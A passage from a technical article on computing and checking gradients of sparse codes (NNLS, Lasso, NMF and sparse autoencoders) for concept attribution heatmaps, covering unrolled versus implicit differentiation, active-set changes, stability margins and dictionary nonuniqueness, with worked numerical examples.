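| 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Each step multiplies the error in u by 1 − 1.9θ, which is −0.9. After t steps the error contains (1 − 1.9θ)ᵗ, and differentiating this with respect to θ produces a factor of t. The error in ∂u/∂θ therefore behaves like t × 0.9ᵗ, which rises before it falls. Because 1 − 1.9θ does not depend on b, the error in ∂u/∂b has no factor of t and falls at every step.

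Scieur and colleagues prove that, for gradient descent on quadratic problems, the step size that solves fastest can make the derivative's error grow for about as many steps as the condition number, reaching a peak on the order of the condition number times the initial error. Smaller steps shorten or remove this growth but slow the solver's convergence. With the Chebyshev method, which adds momentum and has the best worst-case speed on such problems, the error peaks sooner but just as high. In their ridge regression experiments, larger steps lowered the loss but made the derivative's error grow for longer. The proofs cover only quadratics, but the error also grew before shrinking in logistic regression.

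The cause is clearer in Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, which covers any solver that repeats a smooth update and moves closer to the solution by at least a factor ρ each time. They show that

new derivative error ≤ ρ × old derivative error + Γ × current solution error.

The last term arises because backpropagation evaluates the derivative of each update at the solver's current position instead of at the solution. The number Γ measures how much the update's derivatives vary between positions. Over k steps, these contributions add up to the curse, a term proportional to kρᵏ⁻¹Γ.

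For a fixed dictionary and active set, Γ is zero. A gradient step turns u into u − ηDᵀ(Du − a), whose derivative is I − ηDᵀD with respect to the code and ηDᵀ with respect to the activation. Neither derivative depends on the current u, so the curse does not apply to ∂u/∂a, and the gradient's error shrinks steadily from the first step. (The upper bound of Scieur and colleagues still contains a factor of t in this case, but only because it adds the sizes of two terms that cancel.) The decline can still be far too slow, as the near-duplicate atoms show.

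The curse can return if the pipeline refits the dictionary for each activation, since the curvature then depends on the activation too. It can also return with the multiplicative updates common in NMF software, which scale each coefficient by a ratio that depends on the current code, so Γ is nonzero even when the dictionary is frozen.

### Why the usual cures can backfire

Mehmood and colleagues recommend truncation: running the solver as usual but backpropagating only through its last steps. Leaving the first T steps out of the derivative shrinks the harmful term by a further factor of ρᵀ. Truncation also saves computation, because differentiating a step takes more computation than running it. In their example, the computation needed to run and differentiate 500 steps is also enough to run 800 steps and differentiate only the last 400.

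The tests used random least-squares problems with 50 equations and between 2 and 40 unknowns. For the two largest and worst-conditioned sizes, dropping 80% of the derivative steps, the most tested, worked best. With a deliberately small step size, there was little early growth and truncation did not help.

Truncating backpropagation makes a coefficient's gradient less accurate when the dictionary is fixed, because the error that truncation is meant to remove is absent. Once Γ is zero, the gradient's accuracy depends only on how many steps the derivative goes through. On the near-duplicate atoms, backpropagating through the last 20 of 2,000 steps gives (0.52, −0.46), the same gradient as running the solver for only 20 steps.

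Warm starts have the same side effect. Mehmood and colleagues point out that starting close to the solution skips the early steps, where the derivative's error grows most. But a better starting point can also make the unrolled gradient worse, because the solver stops sooner. For example, if the pipeline starts from the exact code (1, 1) and stops as soon as the code no longer changes, it takes one step, and the unrolled gradient is (0.50, 0.00).

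### Before the active set settles

A sparse solver passes through several active sets as it converges, and its update has a different derivative on each. Malézieux, Moreau and Kowalski (2021), in *Understanding Approximate and Unrolled Dictionary Learning for Pattern Recovery*, measured how this affects the Lasso. They generated 50 noisy signals, each with 30 coordinates, from a random dictionary of 50 atoms with about 30% of the atoms active. They solved for the codes with ISTA, a gradient method that sets small coefficients to zero at each step, and compared the unrolled Jacobian with a reference from 10,000 iterations. The Jacobian was unstable for 40% of the signals, and its error could grow very large as they unrolled more iterations.

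Their analysis traces this to steps at which some active atoms should be inactive. Each such step adds an error, and the errors accumulate. These errors fade slowly or not at all if the active atoms are dependent or nearly so, as they must be whenever more than 30 are active in 30 dimensions. Once the solver has found the right active set, the error shrinks at a steady rate. Malézieux and colleagues therefore advise unrolling only a few dozen iterations or truncating the backpropagation, which stabilized the example they plot.

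These derivatives are with respect to the dictionary, because the purpose was to train one, so the 40% figure does not estimate how many heatmaps are unstable. A heatmap needs the derivative with respect to the activation. That derivative also picks up errors while the active set is wrong, but the curse does not add to them. Once the active set is correct, the errors decay as long as the final active atoms are independent. Truncation is sensible here if it drops only the steps before the active set settled and keeps enough later ones for the derivative to converge.

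Tolooshams and Ba (2021) prove in *Stable and Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning* that ISTA can, with high probability, find the right active set in a single step if the current dictionary is close enough to the one that generated the data, its atoms overlap little, the codes are sparse enough and the nonzero coefficients are not too small. Once the set is found and preserved, the derivative is stable. This explains why unrolling can work well on clean synthetic data, but it gives little assurance for a network's activations, because nobody knows which dictionary generated them or whether one did.

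Their other remedy is to keep the penalty in the solver but leave it out of the loss that they backpropagate. They tested it on image denoising with 432 training images. Training with the full Lasso loss was unstable and failed to denoise, while training with the reconstruction error alone stayed stable through full backpropagation. It also reached 25.6 decibels, compared with 25.3 for a version that held the codes constant (higher is better). An attribution can't use this remedy because it differentiates a coefficient, which has no penalty term to leave out.

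### Accuracy that applies only to the loss

Unrolling has a better reputation among people who train dictionaries, partly because of a result that does not apply to attributions. *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum* (Ablin, Peyré and Moreau, 2020) compares three ways to estimate the gradient of an optimal value, such as the smallest achievable reconstruction error, from an unfinished solution: the analytic estimate, which holds the solution constant as in Danskin's theorem; the automatic estimate, which comes from unrolled differentiation; and the implicit estimate.

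If the solution has an error of e, the analytic estimate's error is proportional to e and the implicit estimate's error is proportional to e². When e is 0.01, the analytic estimate is off by about 1% and the implicit estimate by about 0.01%. The automatic estimate's error is close to e² when the solver converges at a steady rate. For least squares, backpropagating through t steps gives exactly the same gradient as the analytic estimate after 2t steps.

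The gain arises because the loss has zero slope with respect to the code at the solution, so an error in the code's Jacobian is multiplied by something close to zero. A coefficient's slope with respect to the code is generally not zero, so the error doesn't cancel. Ablin and colleagues show that for any outer function other than the loss, the analytic estimate no longer estimates the right quantity, and the errors of the other two estimates are only proportional to e. The error from unrolling can be larger still, because this result assumes that the Jacobian converges along with the solution. With the near-duplicate atoms, e is zero after one step, but the gradient is still wrong after 500.

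Blondel and colleagues computed how particles packed in a box rearrange when half of them grow slightly. Backpropagating through the optimizer happened to work for the total energy, which is the optimal value, but typically did not converge for the particles' positions, which are the solution, because the optimizer makes discontinuous changes as it runs. Implicit differentiation gave the position derivatives with the same optimizer.

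For sparse codes, the implicit derivative adds little computation, because its linear system only involves the active atoms, a few dozen even in a dictionary of 100,000. Ablin and colleagues advise that the implicit estimate usually takes much more computation, because it solves a linear system as large as the code, which is true for large dense problems. With 25 atoms, 2,048 channels and 1,000 solver steps, their formulas give about 51 million operations for solving and 1.3 million more for the implicit derivative. Unrolling would double or triple the 51 million and would normally have to store every intermediate code.

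### Which derivative to use, and when to stop

For NNLS or the Lasso with a frozen dictionary, it is best to find the active set with any solver, then compute D_S⁺ directly. Unrolling makes sense if the researcher wants to explain the output of a solver with a fixed number of steps, because it then gives the exact derivative of the reported value. The write-up should give the number of steps, since it is part of the definition of that value.

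A low loss does not reliably show that the solver can stop. Suppose the activation is (2.000, −0.005), just outside the wedge between the near-duplicate atoms. The exact NNLS code is (2.00, 0), with only the first atom active. One step of gradient descent from zero gives roughly (1, 1), with both atoms active, but this code already accounts for 99.7% of the activation's squared length, so a user watching the loss would probably stop there.

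Waiting until the active set stops changing is better but not safe. In this example, both atoms stay active for more than 1,200 steps before the second one drops out. Stopping after 100 steps without a change, for example, would give the wrong set.

A reliable rule tests the active set directly:

1. Take the atoms that are active now and solve ordinary least squares on them, u_S = D_S⁺a, with all other coefficients at zero.
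2. Check that every coefficient in u_S is positive.
3. Compute the rates v = Dᵀ(Du − a) and check that none of the inactive atoms has a negative one.

If both checks pass, the code satisfies all the KKT conditions, so it is an exact solution up to rounding. D_S⁺ is then its Jacobian if the solution is unique and no inactive atom is tied. If either check fails, the solver should continue. In the example, least squares on both atoms gives (2.05, −0.05), and the negative coefficient shows that the set is wrong after a single step. At the activation (1.8, 1.3), where the active-set solver stopped too soon, the rate of −0.024 shows that the set is wrong. For the Lasso, step 1 uses the formula with λs, step 2 checks that the signs agree with s, and step 3 checks that no inactive atom's dot product with the remaining error exceeds λ in absolute value.

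The test gives a yes-or-no answer in place of a tolerance on the loss, except when a coefficient or rate is so close to zero that rounding error determines its sign. The activation is then close to a kink, and more iterations won't make the gradient reliable.

Where this test isn't available, for instance because the inner problem has a different loss, the stopping rule should use the derivative itself. One can tighten the solver's tolerance tenfold, or double the number of unrolled steps, and stop once the gradient changes by less than about 1% over several such rounds. Going from 20 to 40 steps on the near-duplicate atoms leaves the code at (1, 1) but changes the gradient from (0.52, −0.46) to (0.55, −0.93), so the gradient clearly hasn't converged.

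For an unrolled solver with a frozen dictionary, the dot products with the active atoms are an even better measure because their distance from 1 and 0 shows how much error remains. After 2,000 steps they are 0.997 and 0.003. The same check works for an implicit gradient from an iterative linear solver, where that distance is exactly the error left in the linear system.

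## Finding where the set of active atoms changes

Even an exact gradient applies to only one active set. In the running example, with atoms (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the activation (0.9, 0.6) has the code (0.1, 1), so both atoms are active. Suppose covering part of the image lowers a₁ by 0.3. The gradients of the two coefficients are (1, −1.333) and (0, 1.667), so the predicted code is (−0.2, 1). Solving NNLS again gives (0, 0.84). The negative coefficient is obviously wrong, but setting it to zero would still leave the second coefficient at 1 instead of 0.84.

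The active set changes a third of the way along, at (0.8, 0.6), which is the second atom. While a₁ is above 0.8, both atoms are active and u₂ has the gradient (0, 1.667). Below 0.8, only the second atom is active and the gradient is (0.8, 0.6), so the last 0.2 of the fall in a₁ lowers u₂ by 0.16. At (0.8, 0.6), if brightening a pixel raises only a₁, it leaves u₂ unchanged, but darkening the same pixel lowers u₂, so a single attribution score can't describe both effects.

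### Bends and jumps

The code bends at (0.8, 0.6), meaning that its gradient changes abruptly but its coefficients don't. NNLS codes with independent atoms, unique Lasso codes, and the outputs of SAEs with a ReLU, the function max(0, x), all bend this way. Ignoring a bend causes a prediction error proportional to how far the activation moves past it, so a small overshoot causes only a small error.

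Other codes jump, including those from TopK SAEs, JumpReLU SAEs and matching pursuit. A TopK SAE scores every atom and keeps only the k largest positive scores as coefficients, while a JumpReLU SAE keeps every score that exceeds its atom's threshold. Matching pursuit picks atoms one at a time.

The simplest TopK code scores each atom by its dot product with the activation and keeps only the highest score. At (1.81, 0.6) the scores are 1.81 and 1.808, so the code is (1.81, 0). At (1.79, 0.6) they are 1.79 and 1.792, so the code is (0, 1.792). Moving the activation by 0.02 has reduced the first coefficient by 1.81. The gradient of u₁ is (1, 0) before the jump and (0, 0) after it, and neither value shows that a jump is near. The reconstruction moves from (1.81, 0) to about (1.43, 1.08), which is 57 times as far as the activation moved.

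Matching pursuit with two picks jumps at the same place, from (1.81, 0.36) to (0.36, 1.79), because the order of the picks reverses. Refitting both coefficients by least squares gives roughly (1, 1) on either side, which removes the jump. Refitting can't remove the jump when the two orders end with different sets of atoms.

### What is true at a kink

Backpropagation returns a number at a kink, where no derivative exists. Bolte, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Nonsmooth Implicit Differentiation for Machine Learning and Optimization*, give that number a precise meaning by replacing the Jacobian with a conservative Jacobian, a set of matrices at each input. At almost every moment along any reasonable path, multiplying every matrix in the set by the path's direction must give the correct rate of change.

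For almost all activations, the set contains only the ordinary Jacobian. At (0.8, 0.6), it can contain every gradient of u₂ between (0, 1.667) and (0.8, 0.6). If a path crosses the kink, it is there only for an instant, so the choice of gradient has no effect. The choice also doesn't matter along a path that follows the kink straight out from the origin, because u₂ rises by 1 per unit of length under all of these gradients.

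Their main theorem extends the implicit function theorem to such functions. The usual formula stays valid if every matrix that might need inverting is invertible. For the Lasso, this holds if the atoms in the equicorrelation set are linearly independent, which also makes the code unique. Each tied atom then gets a number q between 0 and 1, which corresponds to the slope that the software assigns to max(0, x) at x = 0. Bolte and colleagues differentiate with respect to the penalty, but the same calculation works for an NNLS code and its activation. At (0.8, 0.6), the gradient of u₂ is (0, 1.667) for q = 1, (0.588, 0.882) for q = 0.5 and (0.8, 0.6) for q = 0, so the heatmap at a kink depends on a programming convention. The unrolled Jacobian that Malézieux and colleagues analyze uses q = 0.

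The convention can cause an error even where the function has no kink. The expression max(0, −z) + z − max(0, z) equals zero for every z, but with q = 0, backpropagation gives it a slope of 1 at z = 0. When Bolte and colleagues put this expression inside an implicit equation, the software computed the wrong derivative at the origin. Such errors affect a negligible set of inputs.

Bolte and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent with these derivatives still approaches critical points from almost every starting point, under mild assumptions. The theory also provides a guarantee for attributions made with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path and multiplies it by the change in the input. The result is the exact change in any coefficient that has kinks but no jumps. Between (0.9, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.6), the average gradient of u₂ has a first entry of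 0.533, and multiplying this by −0.3 gives the true change of −0.16.

Averaging gradients doesn't help when the code jumps. In the TopK example, the average gradient of u₁ predicts a change of −0.01, but the true change is −1.81. The theory excludes such codes because it requires a locally Lipschitz function, meaning one where small moves have proportionately small effects.

Bolte and colleagues also built examples that break the invertibility condition. In one, the outer problem pulls a point (x, y) towards an inner solution that is (3, 5) when −3x + y + 2 is positive and (0, 0) when it is negative. The inner solution is constant on each side of the line between the two regions, so the computed derivative of zero is correct there. But (3, 5) lies on the negative side and (0, 0) on the positive side, so when the point crosses the line, the inner solution switches and the point is pulled back.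 Gradient descent settled into a cycle that contains no critical point. This happened with two software packages and when they perturbed the problem slightly.

The other example is a case of the vanishing curvature described earlier, with a fourth-power inner loss and a unique, smooth solution. Gradient ascent with the implicit gradient traced a path resembling the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic curve, even though the function being maximized is a simple quadratic. Small numerical errors contribute to the failure, which doesn't involve any change in the active set.

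### Solvers near a kink

*Automatic differentiation of nonsmooth iterative algorithms* (Bolte, Pauwels and Vaiter, 2022) studies backpropagation through a solver whose steps have kinks. It assumes that each step brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor, and that the step's generalized derivatives shrink vectors by the same factor. The unrolled derivative then converges to the true Jacobian for almost all inputs. At a kink, it approaches a set of possible limits, which can be larger than the set that implicit differentiation allows because backpropagation can use a different generalized derivative at each step.

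Momentum is an exception. With the heavy-ball method, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, the derivatives may diverge even when the solution converges quickly, although this doesn't happen with smooth functions. FISTA also uses momentum, which is another reason to compute D_S⁺ directly.

A solver also needs to be more accurate near a kink. *Nonsmooth Implicit Differentiation* (Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo, 2024) bounds the error in a step's derivative by a constant times the error in the solution. The constant is an ordinary smoothness constant L when the solver's error is smaller than R, roughly the distance to the nearest place where a different formula applies. For larger errors, the constant is L + M/R, where M is the size of the change in the derivative.

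For a ReLU whose exact input is 0.01, M is 1 and R is 0.01, so the second constant is 100. The slope is still right if the solver is off by 0.005, but it can be 0 instead of 1 if the solver is off by 0.02. Grazzi and colleagues prove that both implicit and unrolled derivatives still converge at a steady rate, with better bounds for the implicit one, and they identify cases where kinks make the difference large.

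### The distance to the nearest boundary

Codes that bend and TopK codes are both differentiable almost everywhere, and an activation with a smooth distribution has zero probability of landing exactly on a boundary. But people read an attribution as a prediction of what would happen if part of the input changed, and covering a patch or replacing a word moves the activation by a finite amount. The reliability of that prediction therefore depends on how many activations lie within that distance of a boundary. The number of boundaries also grows with the number of atoms. If each of 32 active atoms independently had a 2% chance of dropping out after some change to the input, at least one would drop out for about 48% of inputs.

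For NNLS with a frozen dictionary, the distance has a simple formula. While the active set stays the same, each coefficient is a linear function of the activation with the gradient gᵢ (a row of D_S⁺), so it reaches zero at a distance of

uᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖.

An inactive atom j enters when its rate vⱼ reaches zero, which happens at a distance of

vⱼ / ‖nⱼ‖,

where nⱼ is the part of the atom that is perpendicular to all the active atoms. The smallest of these distances is exactly how far the activation can move in any direction without changing the active set. At (0.9, 0.6) the first atom gives 0.1/1.667 = 0.06. At (0.6, 0.6), where that atom is inactive, v₁ is 0.072 and n₁ has length 0.6, so the distance is 0.12.

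Poor conditioning brings the boundaries closer. With the near-duplicate atoms used earlier, (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.0998), the activation for the code (1, 1) has a length of 2. A change of only 0.1 in that activation can remove one of the atoms from the active set, even though both coefficients are as large as they can be together.

A nearby boundary doesn't always matter for the concept under study. When atom j enters, the gradient of coefficient i changes from gᵢ to

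gᵢ − (gᵢ · dⱼ)gⱼ,

where gⱼ is the new atom's own gradient. If gᵢ · dⱼ is zero, nothing happens to the heatmap for concept i. In the running example, the second concept's gradient (0.8, 0.6) has a dot product of 0.8 with the first atom. When that atom enters, the gradient therefore becomes (0.8, 0.6) − 0.8 × (1, −1.333) = (0, 1.667). A pipeline can use this formula to ignore the boundaries that have little effect on the concept in question.

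### The encoder gap

A margin condition for the Lasso predates its use in explanations. Mehta and Gray (2012) used it in *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding* to determine when a sparse code is stable enough for a classifier to learn from. Each atom has a slack, λ − |dⱼ · (a − Du)|, which is how far the absolute value of its dot product with the remaining error is below λ, the level at which the atom can enter. The s-margin is the (s + 1)th smallest slack in the dictionary. Active atoms have zero slack, so if s is the number of active atoms, the s-margin is the slack of the inactive atom closest to entering.

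Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, call this quantity the encoder gap and use it to study deliberate attacks on the input. They prove that if the input moves by a distance ν, and the gap is more than 2ν, the code moves by at most

ν / √(1 − η_s),

where 1 − η_s is a lower limit on σ_min² for every set of s atoms of length 1. Earlier stability results had to assume that a sparse code really generated the data. The gap needs no such assumption, and anyone can compute it from the solution.

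The factor of 2 in the published lemma is larger than necessary. The remaining error a − Du is the closest point to a in a convex set (the vectors whose dot products with all atoms are at most λ in absolute value). Moving a by ν therefore moves the remaining error by at most ν, and no atom of length 1 can lose more than ν of slack, so a gap larger than ν is enough. For the activation (0.6, 0.6) with λ = 0.1, the code is (0, 0.74) and the gap is 0.092. The lemma covers moves of up to 0.046 and this argument covers moves of up to 0.092, while the exact distance is 0.092/0.6 = 0.153.

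Neither version keeps the whole active set fixed. The gap stops inactive atoms from entering, but it lets active ones leave, which is harmless for a stable code but not for a gradient. Mehta and Gray have a second theorem that also requires every active coefficient to be large enough, and it guarantees an identical active set. The version for a change in the activation needs two things:

- every inactive atom has a slack of more than ν;
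- every active coefficient is larger than ν/σ_min in absolute value, where σ_min belongs to the active atoms.

Both papers also rely on a technique that doesn't work for attributions. If one inactive atom is almost tied, Mehta and Gray raise s by one, which leaves that atom out of the calculation and usually gives a much larger margin. The code is still stable, but the almost tied atom can become active and change the gradient.

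Sulam and colleagues found positive gaps with learned dictionaries on images of handwritten digits and small photographs. A larger λ allows a larger gap, because λ is the most slack any atom can have, but it also makes the code less expressive. The researchers used the gap to certify that a classifier's label won't change. On 200 digits, this certificate did about as well as randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's decisions over noisy copies of the input. But the label can stay the same through many changes in the active set, so certifying it doesn't guarantee that the heatmap is stable.

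Mehta and Gray's two theorems are about changes to the dictionary, and the first applies only when the change is very small. With λ = 0.2 and a margin of 0.1, it covers changes of up to about 0.00005 in the dictionary's norm.

### Removing one feature from a language model

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) contains the most detailed measurements of active sets changing in real networks. An attribution graph connects the atoms of one SAE, which this literature calls features, to the features of an SAE at a later layer. Each connection is the derivative of a later feature's score with respect to an earlier feature's coefficient. The standard way to use the graph multiplies these derivatives by a change in the earlier coefficient and adds the results to the later coefficients, which keeps the later layer's active set frozen.

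Li proposes a "margin graph" that applies the same derivatives to all the scores, including those of inactive features, and selects the top k again. A feature's margin is how far its score has to move, with the other scores fixed, before the feature enters or leaves the selection.

The experiments use five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each pair covering two successive layers of a small language model (Pythia-70M, a variant of it, or Pythia-160M). Each SAE has 32,768 features and keeps 16 or 32 of them active. Li added a public pair of ReLU SAEs and trained eight more TopK pairs with 16,384 features per SAE. At 512 positions in held-out text, Li multiplied the coefficient of every active feature in the earlier layer by 0, 0.5 or 0.9, then ran the model's next block on the altered activation to get the true change in the later code. A prediction's error is the length of the difference between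 the predicted and true changes, divided by the length of the true change. A perfect prediction therefore scores 0, and predicting no change scores 1.

These are the results when the coefficient is set to zero, with median errors:

| SAE pair | Features kept | Active set changes | Error with set frozen | Error with set chosen again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 16 | 84% | 0.739 | 0.121 |
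| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | 16 | 74% | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4 and 5 | 16 | 89% | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 32 | 89% | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M variant, layers 3 and 4 | 16 | 88% | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| Li's own, Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 32 | 92% | 0.842 | 0.050 |
| ReLU, Pythia-70M variant, layers 3 and 4 | about 87 | 69% | 0.075 | 0.022 |

With the selection frozen, the TopK predictions are only slightly better than predicting no change. The features that enter or leave the selection account for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the code on the public TopK pairs. Their coefficients typically move 6 to 10 times as far as their scores, because each one goes from zero to roughly the cutoff or back. Features often cross zero on the ReLU pair too, but those that do account for only 5% of the change. The ReLU and TopK SAEs also differ in their training,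 so the comparison isn't controlled, but one would expect this difference because a ReLU code changes continuously, while a TopK code jumps when the selection changes.

The derivative is much more reliable for smaller interventions, and accurate for most of them. Multiplying a coefficient by 0.9 changes the active set in 19% to 25% of cases on the public TopK pairs, and the median error with a frozen set is at most 0.02. But researchers more often remove a feature entirely, and that is usually what people have in mind when they ask what a feature does.

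Li proves that choosing the active features again gives the exact code if the block between the two layers is linear (up to a constant) along the intervention, so all the remaining error comes from the block's curvature. The cutoff has to be updated along with the scores, because a feature can enter the TopK without its own score rising if others fall. On the main Pythia-70M pair, keeping the old cutoff gives a median error of 0.516 over the three sizes of intervention, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph.

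The margin and the predicted change together identify the features that will enter much better than either does alone. Given the right number of entering features, using both was correct 85% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the features with the smallest margins and 3% for picking those with the largest predicted increase.

Li also tested a rule for when to trust a prediction about whether a feature is active. The rule accepts a prediction if the predicted margin exceeds an estimate of the possible error in the scores and the intervention isn't too large. On held-out positions it accepted 59% to 87% of the predictions about single interventions, about 668 million in total, and none was wrong. Most of these are easy cases, because nearly all features are inactive and far from the cutoff. The rule accepted 32% to 57% of the predictions that a feature is active.

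The margin graph is less useful when many features change together. When Li removed all 16 active features on the main pair, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly worse than the frozen version's 0.631. Averaging the block's derivative at five points along the intervention before selecting again reduced the error to 0.124. This works even though the code jumps, because the averaging applies only to the scores, which change smoothly, and the selection comes afterwards.

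In practice, it is often easier to skip the prediction and recompute the true codes. For 48 interventions at one position, recomputing them took 2.9 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, while the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds.

### Better coefficients, worse predictions of the output

Li tested whether more accurate coefficients better predict what the model does, using subject–verb agreement prompts such as "The author near the cabinets", where the correct verb is "is", not "are". For each intervention at layer 3, Li wrote the predicted layer 4 coefficients back into the model and ran it to the end. The error is the difference between the resulting change in the model's preference for the correct verb and the change that the real intervention causes. Li fixed the criteria in advance and excluded interventions with very small effects, leaving 4,893 of 9,600.

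| Coefficients written back | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Frozen active set | 0.146 |
| Frozen set plus randomly chosen entering features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact coefficients | 0.269 |
| Active set chosen again | 0.285 |

The margin graph did worst, and even the exact coefficients did worse than assuming that nothing changes. So the problem comes from writing a TopK code back into the model, not from the margin graph predicting the code badly.

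An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, and Li's procedure adds back the part that the SAE missed before the intervention. In the earlier TopK example, the SAE reconstructs the activation (1.81, 0.6) as (1.81, 0), so the missing part is (0, 0.6). After the activation moves to (1.79, 0.6), the exact code reconstructs it as (1.43, 1.08). Adding the old missing part gives (1.43, 1.68), which is far from the true activation. With a frozen active set, the reconstruction is (1.79, 0), and adding the old missing part gives exactly (1.79, 0.6).

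Inside the real model, the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses also changes, and this cancels most of the jump. Li proves that when one feature replaces another, the reconstruction must move by at least the cutoff times the distance between their atoms, minus a term that shrinks with the intervention. On the public TopK pairs, the entering and leaving features typically moved the reconstruction 1.25 to 1.72 times as far as the whole activation moved. On the ReLU pair, the ratio was 0.045.

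The same thing happens when a prediction passes through two blocks. If it goes through the middle layer as a decoded code, the error two layers later is 0.884 with the active set frozen and 0.999 with the set chosen again. Using exact coefficients at the middle layer doesn't help (0.996). Multiplying the derivatives of both blocks, without decoding anything in between, gives an error of 0.053.

The agreement test covers one task and one pair of SAEs. (Li prepared a second task, but the model wasn't good enough at it.) It still gives a reason to keep two questions apart. Someone who wants to know which features an intervention turns on should choose the active set again. For a prediction of the model's behaviour, it is better to follow the activation itself, because a TopK code can change a great deal when the network has hardly changed. (Features just below the cutoff also turn out to matter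 when Li compares graphs from different training runs.)

### What carries over to solved codes

None of these SAEs solves an inner optimization problem, so the percentages don't estimate how often an NNLS or Lasso code changes its active set. But for both SAEs and inner solvers, a gradient computed before a change is valid only for the old active set, and a large enough change alters that set. The counterpart of Li's remedy is to predict the new activation and then solve for the code again.

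A solved code does not have these jumps if it is unique. Its reconstruction also never moves farther than the activation does. For NNLS, the reconstruction is the closest point to the activation among all nonnegative combinations of the atoms, and projecting two points onto a convex set never increases the distance between them. In the running example, the activation moves by 0.3, from (0.9, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.6), and the reconstruction moves by 0.25. The Lasso's reconstruction has the same property. The cause of the poor agreement results is therefore absent, but writing a solved code back into a model would still omit any change in the part of the activation that the dictionary misses.

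This makes the ReLU pair the better guide, though probably too optimistic a one, because when a feature of a ReLU SAE crosses zero, only its own coefficient changes slope. In a solved code, the coefficient of every atom that overlaps with the entering or leaving atom also changes slope, as u₂ did at (0.8, 0.6).

The bends can also be so sharp that they are almost jumps. With the near-duplicate atoms, moving the activation by 0.2, from (2, 0) to twice the second atom, changes the code from (2, 0) to (0, 2). If the optimal code isn't unique, the code can actually jump whenever the solver switches from one optimal code to another.

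Repeating the earlier check of a gradient against a recomputed code would give figures like Li's for a solved code, with little extra work. The new check would cover a patch or replace a word instead of making a tiny change, and would record how often the active set changed and how far off the prediction was.

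## Checking whether the dictionary itself is reproducible

All the checks so far hold the dictionary fixed. But the dictionary is also learned by optimization, usually from a random starting point, so a second run may return different atoms. The gradients then change too, because D_S⁺ depends only on the active atoms. A heatmap can therefore pass all the earlier checks and still depend on which training run produced the dictionary.

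### Why joint NMF has a singular matrix

When NMF fits the dictionary D and the codes U together, the function F in CRAFT's appendix consists of four sets of equations. Let V hold the dual variables for the codes and Y those for the dictionary:

1. V = Dᵀ(DU − A)
2. Y = (DU − A)Uᵀ
3. UᵢⱼVᵢⱼ = 0 for every coefficient
4. DᵢⱼYᵢⱼ = 0 for every entry of the dictionary

If we multiply each atom in a solution of F = 0 by any positive number cᵢ and divide its coefficients by the same number, the result also solves F = 0. If C is the diagonal matrix of these numbers, D becomes DC and U becomes C⁻¹U. The product DU stays the same, so V becomes CV by equation 1 and Y becomes YC⁻¹ by equation 2. Each dual variable is multiplied by the number that divides its coefficient or dictionary entry, so the products in equations 3 and 4 are still zero.

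Implicit differentiation has to invert the square matrix of F's derivatives with respect to the unknowns. If one cᵢ varies smoothly, the solution moves but F stays at zero, so the matrix sends the nonzero direction of movement to zero and has no inverse. Each atom contributes one such direction. With 25 atoms and 1,000 crops, there are 152,400 unknowns, but the matrix has rank at most 152,375. A more accurate solver or more data can't make it invertible.

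The smallest case has one atom d, one coefficient u and one activation a = 1, all single numbers. Any positive d and u with du = 1 fit perfectly. An iterative linear solver may not report a problem, because it can return the pseudoinverse's answer, but that answer depends on the arbitrary scale of d. When a rises by 1%, the pseudoinverse gives an increase in u of 0.5% if d = 1, 0.94% if d = 2 and 0.06% if d = 0.5. Only the derivative of the product du is the same in all three cases.

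Masiha and colleagues describe this geometry for bilevel problems in general: the second-derivative matrix sends a direction to zero exactly when that direction runs along the set of solutions. Their theorem doesn't cover joint NMF because it requires the set of solutions to be bounded, and in joint NMF an atom can grow without limit while its coefficients shrink.

### What normalizing and freezing can fix

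Requiring every atom to have length 1 removes the freedom to rescale. In the one-number case, d stays at 1 and ∂u/∂a is 1. The requirement has to be one of the equations the software differentiates, because rescaling the atoms after the fit doesn't change F or its singular matrix. SAEs have a similar freedom, which standard training removes by keeping the atoms at length 1 (Paulo and Belrose, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*).

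Freezing the dictionary also avoids the problem for new images, since the atoms are no longer unknowns. But the frozen atoms keep whatever lengths the factorization gave them. If an atom comes out twice as long, its coefficient and gradient are half as large on every image. The heatmap has the same pattern, but comparing its strength with that of another concept's heatmap makes sense only after rescaling both atoms to length 1.

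Neither remedy stops atoms from mixing. Suppose all activations lie between the two atoms of the running example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). We can replace the second atom with any atom of length 1 between (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), such as (0.6, 0.8), and the dictionary will still reproduce every activation exactly with nonnegative coefficients. The gradient of u₁ at the activation (1.8, 0.6) can therefore be anything from (1, −1.333) to (1, 0), and nothing in NMF favors one of these dictionaries over another.

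This kind of mixing is possible whenever one atom is nonzero only in channels where another atom is nonzero. Subtracting a small enough multiple ε of the first atom from the second then makes no entry negative, and adding εu₂ to u₁ keeps the product DU unchanged.

The same trade is possible in the codes. If every crop that contains wheels also contains road, a user can add some of the road atom to the wheel atom and lower the road coefficient on those crops to compensate. A user can check for both patterns by comparing the zeros of every pair of atoms and every pair of concepts. If either pattern appears, the factorization isn't unique, but it may not be unique even if neither appears.

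The fit can also have separate local minima. Suppose activations of equal length point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, equally often, and a sparse method has two atoms but can use only one per activation. It can put the atoms at 22.5 and 90 degrees, or at 0 and 67.5. Both choices have the same error, and any small change to either one increases it, so the starting point determines which one the method returns. Paulo and Belrose attribute the seed dependence of SAEs to local minima like these.

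### When the data determine the dictionary

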